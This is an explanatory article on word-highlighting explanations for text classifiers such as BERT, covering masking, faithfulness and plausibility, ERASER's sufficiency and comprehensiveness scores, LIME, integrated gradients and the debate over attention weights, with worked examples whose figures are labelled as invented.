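# Explaining text classifiers by highlighting words, and the problem of masked inputs

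## Text classifiers, mask symbols and highlights

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or sort hospital notes by the patient's likely length of stay. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks with many millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from those numbers. One common remedy is to mark a few words of the input, called a highlight, and offer them as the reason. To find or check these words, researchers usually remove words from the text, often replacing each with a placeholder written [MASK], and record how the classifier's output changes. How informative that change is depends on the texts the classifier was trained on, and ordinary training for classification uses only complete texts.

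### From a review to a probability

Take a one-line film review, invented for the purpose:

> the plot is thin but the acting is superb

The classifier first splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that it handles as units. BERT, a Google language model used in much of the research on highlights, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A common word is a single token, while a rarer word such as "flightless" is split into two, "flight" and "less". The review can count as nine tokens.

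Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns during training. In *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the input for each token is the sum of three such lists, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text when the input is a pair. Without the position, the network could not distinguish the review from one that praises the plot and calls the acting thin. In the smaller version of BERT, each list has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers, and every layer recomputes each token's list using the lists of all the other tokens, to the left and to the right. By the last layer, the numbers for "superb" also carry information about "but" and "acting", so removing one word changes the numbers for every word that remains.

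BERT also places a special classification token in front of every text. Its final list of numbers, C, serves as a summary of the whole. To build a classifier with K classes, Devlin and colleagues add a single table of weights W, with one row per class, and compute

probabilities = softmax(C Wᵀ)

The product C Wᵀ gives one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the review gets raw scores of 1.22 for "positive" and −1.22 for "negative". The probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08, so the classifier predicts "positive" with a confidence of 0.92.

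### Pretraining with gaps, fine-tuning without them

A BERT classifier is trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no labels. BERT's pretraining text was a collection of books (800 million words) and the English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words), and the main task was to predict hidden words from the words around them. A model trained this way is called a masked language model.

The procedure picks 15% of the token positions at random. At 80% of the picked positions it writes [MASK] over the token, at 10% it substitutes a random token, and at the remaining 10% it leaves the token alone. About 12% of all tokens thus become [MASK], 1.5% turn into some arbitrary word, and another 1.5% stay as they were, although the network must predict them all the same. In a text as short as the review the procedure would typically pick one position. If it picked the last, the input would most likely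 become

> the plot is thin but the acting is [MASK]

The network outputs a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens at that position, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the original word, "superb". A "but" after a complaint usually leads to praise, so a well-trained model should use this context to rate "superb" or "great" above "awful".

The second stage, standard fine-tuning, turns the pretrained model into a classifier. Developers add the table W and continue training on labelled texts, such as film reviews with their verdicts. All the parameters change, including those from pretraining. Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning for any of their results takes an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors. The training texts are complete and contain no [MASK] symbols.

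Because [MASK] is frequent in pretraining but absent from fine-tuning, Devlin and colleagues left some of the picked tokens visible to reduce the mismatch. On a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, a model pretrained with every picked token replaced by [MASK] reached 84.3% accuracy after fine-tuning, against 84.2% for the standard mixture. The mixture helped more in finding names in text when they used the pretrained network's representations without fine-tuning it, scoring 94.9 against 94.0. Fine-tuning therefore adapts the model very well to complete text. But these experiments only tested models trained with masks on text without them. Explaining a classifier by masking gives masked text to a model fine-tuned on complete text, and the results above are not evidence about that case.

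The 15% rate is a convention, and newer models depart from it. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues pretrained ModernBERT with 30% of tokens masked (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024). Park, Lee and Kang found that lower rates produce better classifiers and higher rates better search engines, and they mixed texts masked at 5% with texts masked at 50% (*UltraBERT*, 2026). Models of this family remain in wide use because they process large volumes of text at little cost, and Warner and colleagues observed that working systems often still run on the original BERT.

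### Importance scores and highlights

An importance score is a number that represents a token's effect on the prediction. A highlight is a subset of the tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the highlight as a string with one digit per token, which is one if the token was important to the decision and zero otherwise. They call this string a binary mask. The term is easy to confuse with the symbol [MASK], which stands for a hidden word, whereas a one in the binary mask means that the word stays visible.

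The simplest way to score tokens is to mask one at a time and subtract the new confidence from the old. The table illustrates this method on the review, and all its figures are invented.

| Token masked | Probability of "positive" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.92 | |
| the (first) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| plot | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| is (first) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| thin | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| but | 0.82 | 0.10 |
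| the (second) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| acting | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| is (second) | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| superb | 0.35 | 0.57 |

To turn the scores into a highlight, one keeps the k highest-scoring words. With k = 2, the highlight is "but … superb", or 000010001 as a binary mask. With k = 3, the third word is "acting" if words are ranked by signed score, but "thin", which counted against the verdict, if they are ranked by absolute score. The highlight does not show which ranking was used, so a reader may well wonder why "thin" is marked in a review classified as positive. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) note in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that most of the literature does not distinguish between the two conventions, and that the details are often found only in the code.

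The number k is also a choice. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets for comparing explanations, sets k for each dataset to the average length of the highlights that people marked. That length depends heavily on the instructions people receive. ERASER includes a set of film reviews whose original annotators did not have to mark all the evidence, and DeYoung and colleagues had part of the set marked again by people who did. According to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), the first marking covers 7.2% of the words on average and the second 31.4%. Other papers fix a percentage in advance. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), for example, displays the top 10% of tokens, which would leave only "superb" in the review.

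Highlights are easier to read than lists of scores, but they omit the size and sign of each score. Neither form shows how words act together. In the review, "but" presumably matters because of the words on either side of it, and a single score for "but" cannot express that. Some explanations therefore score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer phrases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) covers both types and describes one score per token as the most common form.

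Terminology varies by author. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of datasets, defines highlights as subsets of the input that explain a prediction, and lists "extractive rationale" and, in fact-checking, "evidence" as other names. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer "highlight" because "rationale" suggests a human-like intention behind the selection. A person asked to justify the verdict on the review would probably mark "the acting is superb". A highlight is plausible if it agrees with such a marking, whether or not it is faithful, meaning true to what the classifier relied on.

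### Where highlights came from and who uses them

The first highlights of this kind were teaching material for machines. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, reasoned that an annotator who has read a whole review in order to label it has already found the evidence, and might as well mark it. One of them went through 1,800 film reviews and marked between eight and nine passages in each, on average. From every review x they then made altered copies v, each with one marked passage deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. For a positive review the condition reads

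w · x − w · v ≥ μ

where w holds the classifier's weights, each product is a score for "positive", and μ is the margin by which the original must win. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The marked passages were far from the whole story, however. A classifier that trained only on them did worse than one that trained only on the text left over after their removal, so words that a careful reader passes over can still be of use to a machine.

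Removing words can also be a way to examine a network after training. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) gave this method a general form in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased single words, or single numbers inside a word's embedding, and measured the effect on the probability P that the network gave to the correct label. Their score is the relative increase in −log P. With the invented figures for the review, masking "superb" raises −log P from 0.083 to 1.05, a score of about 11.6, while "thin" scores about −0.6. Because the increase is divided by the starting value of −log P, scores can be very large when P starts close to 1. In one of their sentiment models, "masterpiece" averaged 104.

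Negative scores were useful for finding errors. In a negatively labelled review that began "flat, but with a revelatory performance", erasing "revelatory" improved the network's prediction more than any other erasure Li and colleagues list. They also trained a second program to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision, which produces a highlight without ranking the words first.

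Jacovi and Goldberg describe three situations in which people use highlights. Someone affected by a decision may want to dispute it, for instance by pointing to a passage that the classifier ignored. A developer can use a highlight to tell whether an error came from using the wrong words or from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right ones. A user who does not know the correct answer may trust the classifier more or less depending on whether the highlighted words look sensible. In medicine, *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) examines models that predict the length of a hospital stay from free-text notes. It uses LIME, a method that computes word scores from the model's outputs on many altered copies of a text. Across 20 discharge summaries, words such as articles and prepositions often dominated the explanations, and a doctor would learn little from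 those. But function words can matter, as "but" does in the film review, so an odd-looking highlight can be either a poor explanation or an accurate account of an odd classifier.

### Taking a word out

To learn whether "superb" mattered, one removes it and compares the outputs. In the invented table, the confidence falls from 0.92 to 0.35. The classifier may have relied on the word, or its output may be erratic on any text containing [MASK], because fine-tuning never included one. In the second case, the fall would be little evidence that "superb" mattered. This was hardly a problem for Zaidan and colleagues, because their classifier recorded only which of 17,744 word types occurred in a review. Deleting words merely changed a few ones to zeros, and every review is full of zeros. They did foresee the problem for systems that depend on grammar, where deletion leaves broken sentences, and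 suggested replacing each removed word with a special MASK token, eleven years before BERT. Networks like BERT do depend on word order and context, and deletion can leave them with text such as "the plot is thin but the acting is", which is unusual in a film review. The mask symbol did occur in pretraining, but Madsen and colleagues think fine-tuning probably wipes out much of what the model learnt about it. Tests of explanations may also hide anything up to the whole text, whereas BERT's pretraining hid about one token in eight.

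## What it means for a highlight to be faithful

To judge whether masking spoils an explanation, we first have to decide what the explanation should get right. In their 2020 paper on natural language processing (NLP), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that many earlier papers had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

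### Convincing highlights and correct ones

Suppose a classifier is trained on film reviews from two websites. One site publishes mostly praise, and its reviewers often open with "the plot is". The classifier learns to rely on this phrase and outputs "positive" wherever it occurs. That output happens to be right for the review "the plot is thin but the acting is superb".

A highlight on "superb" would satisfy almost any reader of this prediction, but it would be false, because the classifier would have labeled the review positive even if it had said "dreadful" instead. A highlight on "the plot is" would be correct, though it would puzzle the same reader. A developer who saw the false highlight might well release the classifier without checking the training data, which the correct one would probably have prompted them to do.

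Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They conclude that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The test also should not depend on correct labels, because when a classifier is wrong, a faithful highlight marks the words that led to the error, and these may not resemble evidence for the right answer.

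A highlight that helps people is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would work better with this system than without it, because they would trust predictions only when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier reached its output.

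Even a faithful highlight can mislead people. Someone who sees "the plot is" marked in the review may think the classifier weighed the quality of the plot, when it actually used the phrase as a sign that the review came from a particular website. Jacovi and Goldberg returned to the subject in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, which deals with such gaps between what a faithful highlight shows and what people take it to show.

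### A matter of degree

If faithfulness is all or nothing, a single counterexample refutes an explanation method. Jacovi and Goldberg saw many papers refute methods this way, and they expected that counterexamples could always be found. An explanation is far smaller than the computation it describes, so it must lose information, and for some inputs it will not match the computation. For example, a nine-token review has only 512 possible highlights, while the smaller BERT model has 110 million parameters.

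Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for a graded notion. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful for one region of inputs but not another. This seems right, but a graded notion needs a scale and a threshold for how faithful an explanation must be for a judge or a doctor to use it. They left both to the field, which has produced many scales, mostly useful for ranking one method above another, but hardly any thresholds.

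### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two of the most common scales come from ERASER, and they are still in use: *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) adopts both. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that model m gives to its predicted class j for the text x. Let r be the highlight, and x∖r the text without it. DeYoung and colleagues define

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

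sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness is how much confidence the classifier loses when the highlighted words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how much it loses when all the other words are removed, so a low value is good, although the name may suggest otherwise. The next table shows both for the film review, using the ranking of words from the earlier masking example. The figures are again invented.

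| Highlight | "Positive" without it | Comprehensiveness | "Positive" with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| but, superb | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| plot, but, acting, is, superb | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The classifier's confidence on the whole review is 0.92. Removing "but" and "superb" lowers it to 0.25, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.67. Keeping only those two words gives a confidence of 0.90, so the sufficiency is 0.02. The five-word highlight has a negative sufficiency because the classifier is more confident without "thin" than with it.

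Longer highlights have an advantage, since a highlight that covers the entire text has a sufficiency of exactly zero but explains nothing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore either fix one length per dataset or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In a text of nine tokens, rounding up gives highlights of one, one, one, two and five words, so the top word counts three times. The average comprehensiveness is then (3 × 0.57 + 0.67 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.64, and the average sufficiency is 0.01. The ERASER formula also starts its sum one step earlier, at k = 0, and divides by six. If that step stands for the untouched review, it adds a zero, and the average comprehensiveness falls to 0.53. Such details make it risky to compare scores across papers.

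Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, average over 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and they write sufficiency in a more revealing way:

Suff(f, x, e) = f(x)ŷ − f(Replace(x, e))ŷ

Here f is the model, ŷ is its predicted class, and e is the highlight's binary mask. The Replace function puts something uninformative wherever e has a zero. Including Replace in the formula shows that the score also depends on what takes the place of the removed words, which the notation x∖r leaves out.

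### Masking more and more words

A single highlight tests only the top of a ranking. To test the whole ranking, one can mask increasing shares of the text, starting with the most important words, and plot the classifier's performance at each step. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) reduces this curve to one number by comparing it with the curve for randomly chosen words. It measures accuracy or a similar figure over a whole dataset, whereas ERASER's scores use the classifier's confidence on one text at a time.

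Suppose a classifier gives the following accuracies, invented for the purpose:

| Share of tokens masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Most important tokens first | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The gaps between the rows are 0, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0. Joining the points by straight lines gives an area between the curves of 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.1125. The yardstick is the area between the random curve and the floor of 0.50, the accuracy with everything masked, which is 0.20 here. The score is the ratio of the two areas:

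relative area between curves = 0.1125 / 0.20 = 56%

A score of zero means the ranking is no better than chance, and a negative score means it is worse. A ranking would score 100% if masking just the words at the top reduced accuracy to its minimum.

The results support treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Madsen and colleagues scored integrated gradients, a method that adds up the network's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the method scored 56.7% with RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, and −13.9% with an older type of network. With RoBERTa on a set of artificial reading puzzles, it scored −27.9%. On these figures, whether integrated gradients is faithful depends on the model and the task. Accuracy also tended to fall most over the first 10% or 20% of tokens, so the rankings are probably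 more reliable at the top than further down, which favours short highlights.

These figures come from classifiers that Madsen and colleagues retrained after each masking step. In their 2024 paper, they computed the same score on a single classifier that had learnt to process masked text. They masked one word at a time and measured the change in the output. On film reviews, ranking words by the signed change scored 171%, while ranking them by the size of the change alone scored 55%. A signed ranking masks the words that support the prediction first and leaves the words against it in place, so the classifier can switch to the opposite class and do worse than with no text at all. Much of the difference in scores may therefore reflect the choice of ranking convention. Madsen and colleagues also report the area without dividing it, which is 51.6 points for the signed ranking and 16.6 for the unsigned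 one.

### The argument behind the scores

All of these scores rest on a short argument:

1. A word matters to a decision if, and only if, removing it changes the output.
2. Removing a word takes away its information and does nothing else.
3. So the change in the output measures how far the classifier relied on the word.

Redundant words are a problem for premise 1. Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the classifier is 0.97 confident that this is positive. Masking "great" lowers its confidence to 0.95, masking "liked" lowers it to 0.94, and masking both lowers it to 0.52. Masked one at a time, the words get importance scores of 0.02 and 0.03, so neither seems to matter, although the prediction depends almost entirely on the two together. Philosophers discuss the same pattern in cases where two marksmen fire at once and either shot alone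 would have killed the victim.

Removing sets of words handles repetition better. The highlight "great, liked" has a comprehensiveness of 0.45, while "great" alone has only 0.02. But "great" alone should have excellent sufficiency, since one clear word of praise is enough for this classifier. A highlight that is sufficient but not comprehensive therefore probably means that the text repeats itself. Whether it is also a poor highlight depends on whether the reader wanted all the evidence for the prediction or just enough of it. Repetition may be why comprehensiveness is often low on long texts such as film reviews, where most reviewers state their verdict more than once. ERASER's film reviews average 774 tokens, and the best of the word-scoring methods that DeYoung and colleagues tried on them reached a comprehensiveness of only 0.187.

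Another remedy is to recompute the scores after each masking step. Once "great" is masked, masking "liked" lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.52, so its score rises from 0.03 to 0.43 and it is masked next. Madsen and colleagues tested this in 2021 on artificial data with sixteen input numbers, of which four were informative and each of those four could substitute for the others. The test gave the same curve as the known correct order of removal when the scores were recomputed, but not when the ranking was fixed at the start. On real texts they masked 10% of the tokens at a time to save computing, so two redundant words could still both be masked or both be kept in the same step. Removing exactly one token per step, as a check, changed the figures but not their conclusions.

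Words that matter only in combination cause a different difficulty. Take "the plot is not bad", with an invented confidence of 0.80 for "positive":

| Masked | "Positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| bad | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| not, bad | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Premise 1 correctly implies that both words matter, but the amounts are a problem. The separate falls add up to 1.05, which is more than the classifier's entire confidence and over three times the fall from masking both words. The 0.70 is also not the contribution of "not" in any ordinary sense, because if "bad" is already masked, masking "not" as well raises the probability slightly, from 0.45 to 0.50. A one-word highlight chosen by these scores would show "not" as the reason for a favourable classification.

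Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of test to what they call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Doubles and negations both break this independence. They do not endorse the assumption and say that others have rightly criticised it. Scores for sets of words depend on the assumption less than scores for single words, because a set can contain both "not" and "bad", or both "great" and "liked". But the number of sets doubles with every token added, so nobody can test them all for a review of 774 tokens.

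All of these examples take premise 2 for granted, despite the doubts about how classifiers handle masked text.

### Scores and human judgement

If plausibility and faithfulness differ, measurements of the two should sometimes disagree. ERASER allows a direct comparison because people have marked the evidence in its texts. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the tokens of film reviews by attention (the weights a network gives to tokens when it combines them), by gradient (how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a token's embedding), by LIME, and at random. They measured how consistently each ranking placed human-marked tokens above the rest, with higher scores meaning closer agreement.

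| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with human highlights. LIME scores best on both measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but agrees with human highlights hardly more than chance. On a set of common-sense questions, LIME agreed with them less than random scores did (0.544 against 0.594) and again scored best on both faithfulness measures. On two other datasets, however, it came first on agreement and on both faithfulness measures. A method can therefore do well on both agreement and faithfulness, but one is a poor predictor of the other. In later work, *ICE* (2026) found almost no correlation between faithfulness and overlap with human highlights, and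 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a tension between them that is strongest for explanations built from interacting phrases.

The human standard varies between annotators, so a highlight that one finds plausible may not convince another. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied two collections of social media posts in which people marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators' highlights agreed at 0.49 in the English collection and 0.62 in the Portuguese one.

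One can also compute a faithfulness score for human highlights and ask what it shows about them. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) did this for sufficiency. They used six datasets and four language models of similar size, and fine-tuned each model three times per task. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting hate speech and spotting arguments. For every text, they compared the model's probability for the correct label on the full text with its probability on the marked words alone. They then tried to teach the models to find the marked words, and separately trained each classifier with a penalty that pushed its attention towards those words. If a low sufficiency value means a highlight is informative, low values should go with larger gains from such training and with more correct predictions.

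They mostly did not. Across the six datasets, BERT's gains from the attention training correlated at −0.49 with sufficiency. That is the expected direction, but with six data points it could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Sufficiency was unrelated to how well the models learnt to find the marked words. For single texts, the pattern was reversed. Kamp and colleagues compared the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency values, where the model lost the most confidence when given only the highlight, with the tenth that had the lowest. On the task where attention training had helped most, BERT was right 62 percentage points more often on the high-value texts. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

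Arithmetic may explain part of this surprise. If a model misclassifies a text with two possible labels, its probability for the correct label is below 0.5, so the sufficiency value cannot exceed 0.5 and can easily be negative. Very high values are possible only where the model classified the full text correctly. Kamp and colleagues' broader interpretation does not depend on that pattern. They argue that sufficiency reflects how the highlight and the rest of the text interact, and they rename it "contextual impact". If a model uses a shortcut outside the highlight, the value can be high even when the highlight is good evidence. This would happen to "superb" with the classifier that relies on "the plot is". A test of faithfulness ought to give "superb" a bad score there, but that score would not mean the annotator chose badly.

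*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used sufficiency to judge human highlights. Specialists had highlighted 99,125 passages in pathology reports as evidence of where a cancer began. The researchers added these passages to the training data of two classifiers, either all of them or only those above a sufficiency threshold (on a reversed scale, where higher is better). Averaged over 69 cancer sites, one classifier's performance was 0.571 with every passage, 0.586 with a lenient threshold and 0.580 with a strict one. The other's was 0.617, 0.620 and 0.610. Selecting by sufficiency therefore brought no consistent benefit. Adding the same number of complete reports instead worked better for both classifiers (0.611 and 0.625).

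The sharpest conflict between scores and experts appears in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026). The study fine-tuned a BERT model for legal text to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. It used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.77. Two methods, MaRC and ISR, produced the highlights. MaRC searches for a small set of words that is enough for the prediction and whose removal undoes it. ISR scores the words in each text in several ways and keeps the highlight whose masking changes the output most.

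Their scores correct for a problem that Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) had raised in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. Some classifiers stay confident even when every word is hidden, so no highlight can make much difference to them. Let b be the confidence lost when the whole text is masked, a the loss when only the highlight is kept, and c the loss when only the highlight is removed, with negative losses counted as zero. The corrected scores then come down to

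normalised sufficiency = 1 − a/b

normalised comprehensiveness = c/b

and higher is better for both. If the film review with every word masked still received 0.50 for "positive", b would be 0.42, and the highlight "but, superb" would have a normalised sufficiency of 1 − 0.02/0.42 = 0.95.

One legal expert marked the relevant passages in ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on respect for private and family life. This expert knew that the Court had found a violation and saw the facts, but not the Court's reasoning. A second expert then read only the highlights from the first expert, from MaRC and from ISR, and decided whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that there had been one.

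| Highlights | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | Cases failing both expert criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC beat every other method on both scores, but the expert still rejected most of its highlights outright. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or pieces of dates and section numbers. The first expert had marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, for a total of 91 passages and 3,959 tokens, compared with MaRC's 168 passages and 5,183 tokens.

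Ten cases and one judge are a small sample, though four legal experts had refined the criteria on twelve pilot cases beforehand. The scores also favour MaRC, because it looks for masks that do well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the same two measures that decide the ranking. In a further test that removed words and retrained the classifier, ISR did better than MaRC, but neither was the best method. Highlights based on attention had a normalised sufficiency of 0.26, about the same as random ones, yet the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.73 on them alone, the highest of any method.

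The expert's verdict has two possible explanations, and a lawyer cannot tell from the highlights which is true. The classifier may have relied on fragments of dates and phrases, in which case MaRC's highlights are faithful but no lawyer should trust the classifier. Or the masking itself may have changed the output, in which case the highlights reveal little about how the classifier handles a complete case.

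## Highlights computed after the classifier is trained

Methods for explaining a trained classifier give every token a score, and different methods can give the same token very different scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to a BERT classifier's classification of a sentence about a film. One method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learnt to link certain names with praise could have reached opposite conclusions depending on the method.

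Some methods use only the original text. Others also run the classifier on altered versions, so their scores depend on what replaces the missing words. In the table, a forward pass is one run of the classifier on one input, and a backward pass computes gradients from that run.

| Method | What the classifier processes | Baseline or replacement | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | the original text | none | one forward pass |
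| Gradient | the original text | none | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | the original text | none, but a zero vector is implied | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | blends of the text and a baseline | zero vector, or the embedding of a symbol such as [MASK] | 100 to 1,000 passes each way |
| Leave-one-out | one copy per token, without that token | deletion or a placeholder | one forward pass per token, plus one |
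| LIME | many copies, each without a random set of tokens | deletion or a placeholder | 100 to 3,000 forward passes |

### Scores from the original text

Attention weights are a by-product of the classifier's own computation. In the recurrent networks that researchers first studied for this purpose, the network reads the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers hₜ, called a hidden state, for each token t. A small trained component scores the hidden states, and a softmax turns those scores into weights αₜ. The network then computes

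h_α = Σ αₜ hₜ

ŷ = σ(θ · h_α)

where θ is a list of trained weights, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ŷ is the probability of "positive". The weights αₜ then serve as importance scores. BERT has many sets of attention weights in every layer, so anyone who wants one score per token has to select or average them.

For gradient scores, let f(x) be the raw score for the predicted class and xᵢ the embedding of token i. The gradient ∇ᵢf(x) measures how sensitive f is to small changes in xᵢ. It has one entry for each number in the embedding, so the method has to reduce these entries to a single score. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is never negative, so it cannot distinguish words that support the predicted class from words that count against it. The plain mean keeps the sign, but large positive and negative entries cancel out.

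Gradient times input uses a dot product instead:

sᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

Gradient times input estimates how far the score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. This assumption often fails when a classifier is very confident. For example, a classifier might reduce a review to one number x, the amount of praise, and output σ(x). At x = 4, the probability is 0.98 and the slope is only 0.018, so gradient times input is 0.07. But removing all the praise, which reduces x to 0, would lower the probability to 0.50, a fall of 0.48.

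### Scores from altered inputs

Integrated gradients address this problem by averaging the slope over many points between a baseline b and the text x:

sᵢ = (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)) · (xᵢ − bᵢ), for k = 1 to m

In the one-number example, with a baseline of zero and the probability as the output, the average slope is 0.12, and multiplying it by 4 gives the true fall of 0.48. With enough steps, the scores of all tokens add up to f(x) − f(b), so the method divides the difference in output between the text and the baseline among the tokens. A different baseline gives a different total. The points between the text and the baseline are also unusual inputs, because a list of numbers halfway between "superb" and [MASK] is not the embedding of any word.

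Leave-one-out, the method behind the first table of masked words in the film review, gives each token t the score

sₜ = f(x) − f(x without token t)

Each altered copy is missing only one token, the smallest change that removal can make. The drawback is that repeated evidence gets very low importance scores.

LIME removes many tokens at once. It makes copies of the text with random sets of tokens hidden, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which tokens remain visible. If zⱼ is the string of ones and zeros for copy j, LIME chooses the coefficients w that minimise

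Σⱼ πⱼ (w · zⱼ − f(copy j))² + Ω(w)

The factor πⱼ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complicated solutions. The coefficients are the importance scores.

This helps with repetition. In the earlier example "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking "great" or "liked" lowered the confidence from 0.97 to 0.95 or 0.94, and masking both lowered it to 0.52. If LIME used just these four versions with equal weight and no penalty, the best fit would be

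confidence ≈ 0.62 + 0.22 × (great visible) + 0.23 × (liked visible)

Both words now get substantial scores. The fit is still crude, since it predicts an impossible confidence of 1.07 for the full text. LIME's better treatment of repetition also has a drawback, because it relies on copies with much of the text hidden. In the version that Hase and colleagues used, the number of hidden tokens is uniformly random, so a copy lacks about half the text on average.

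### The dispute over attention

Attention weights require no extra computation or altered text, and many papers displayed them as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two properties they expected of a faithful explanation. The weights should roughly agree with other importance scores, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

The agreement test used Kendall's τ to compare rankings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In recurrent networks, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. On film reviews it was 0.37, which means the two rankings put roughly 68% of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Leave-one-out agreed with attention even less on these reviews, at about 0.30. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed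 much better with each other. Attention and gradients also agreed much better in a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging, with a correlation of about 0.65 on the film reviews.

In their second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states of a trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the network put most of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same probability. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. On the text-classification datasets, they could often find weights that were almost as different from the originals as their measure allowed but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. One exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes. When the network predicted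 diabetes, changing the attention usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive.

The formula for h_α shows how the prediction can stay the same when the weights change. Each hidden state can carry information about the whole text. If every hidden state in the review gives a raw score of −4.6 on its own, any weights that add up to 1 also give −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01. A high weight on "waste" then shows that the network relied heavily on the hidden state at that word, but that state may encode the sentiment of the entire review.

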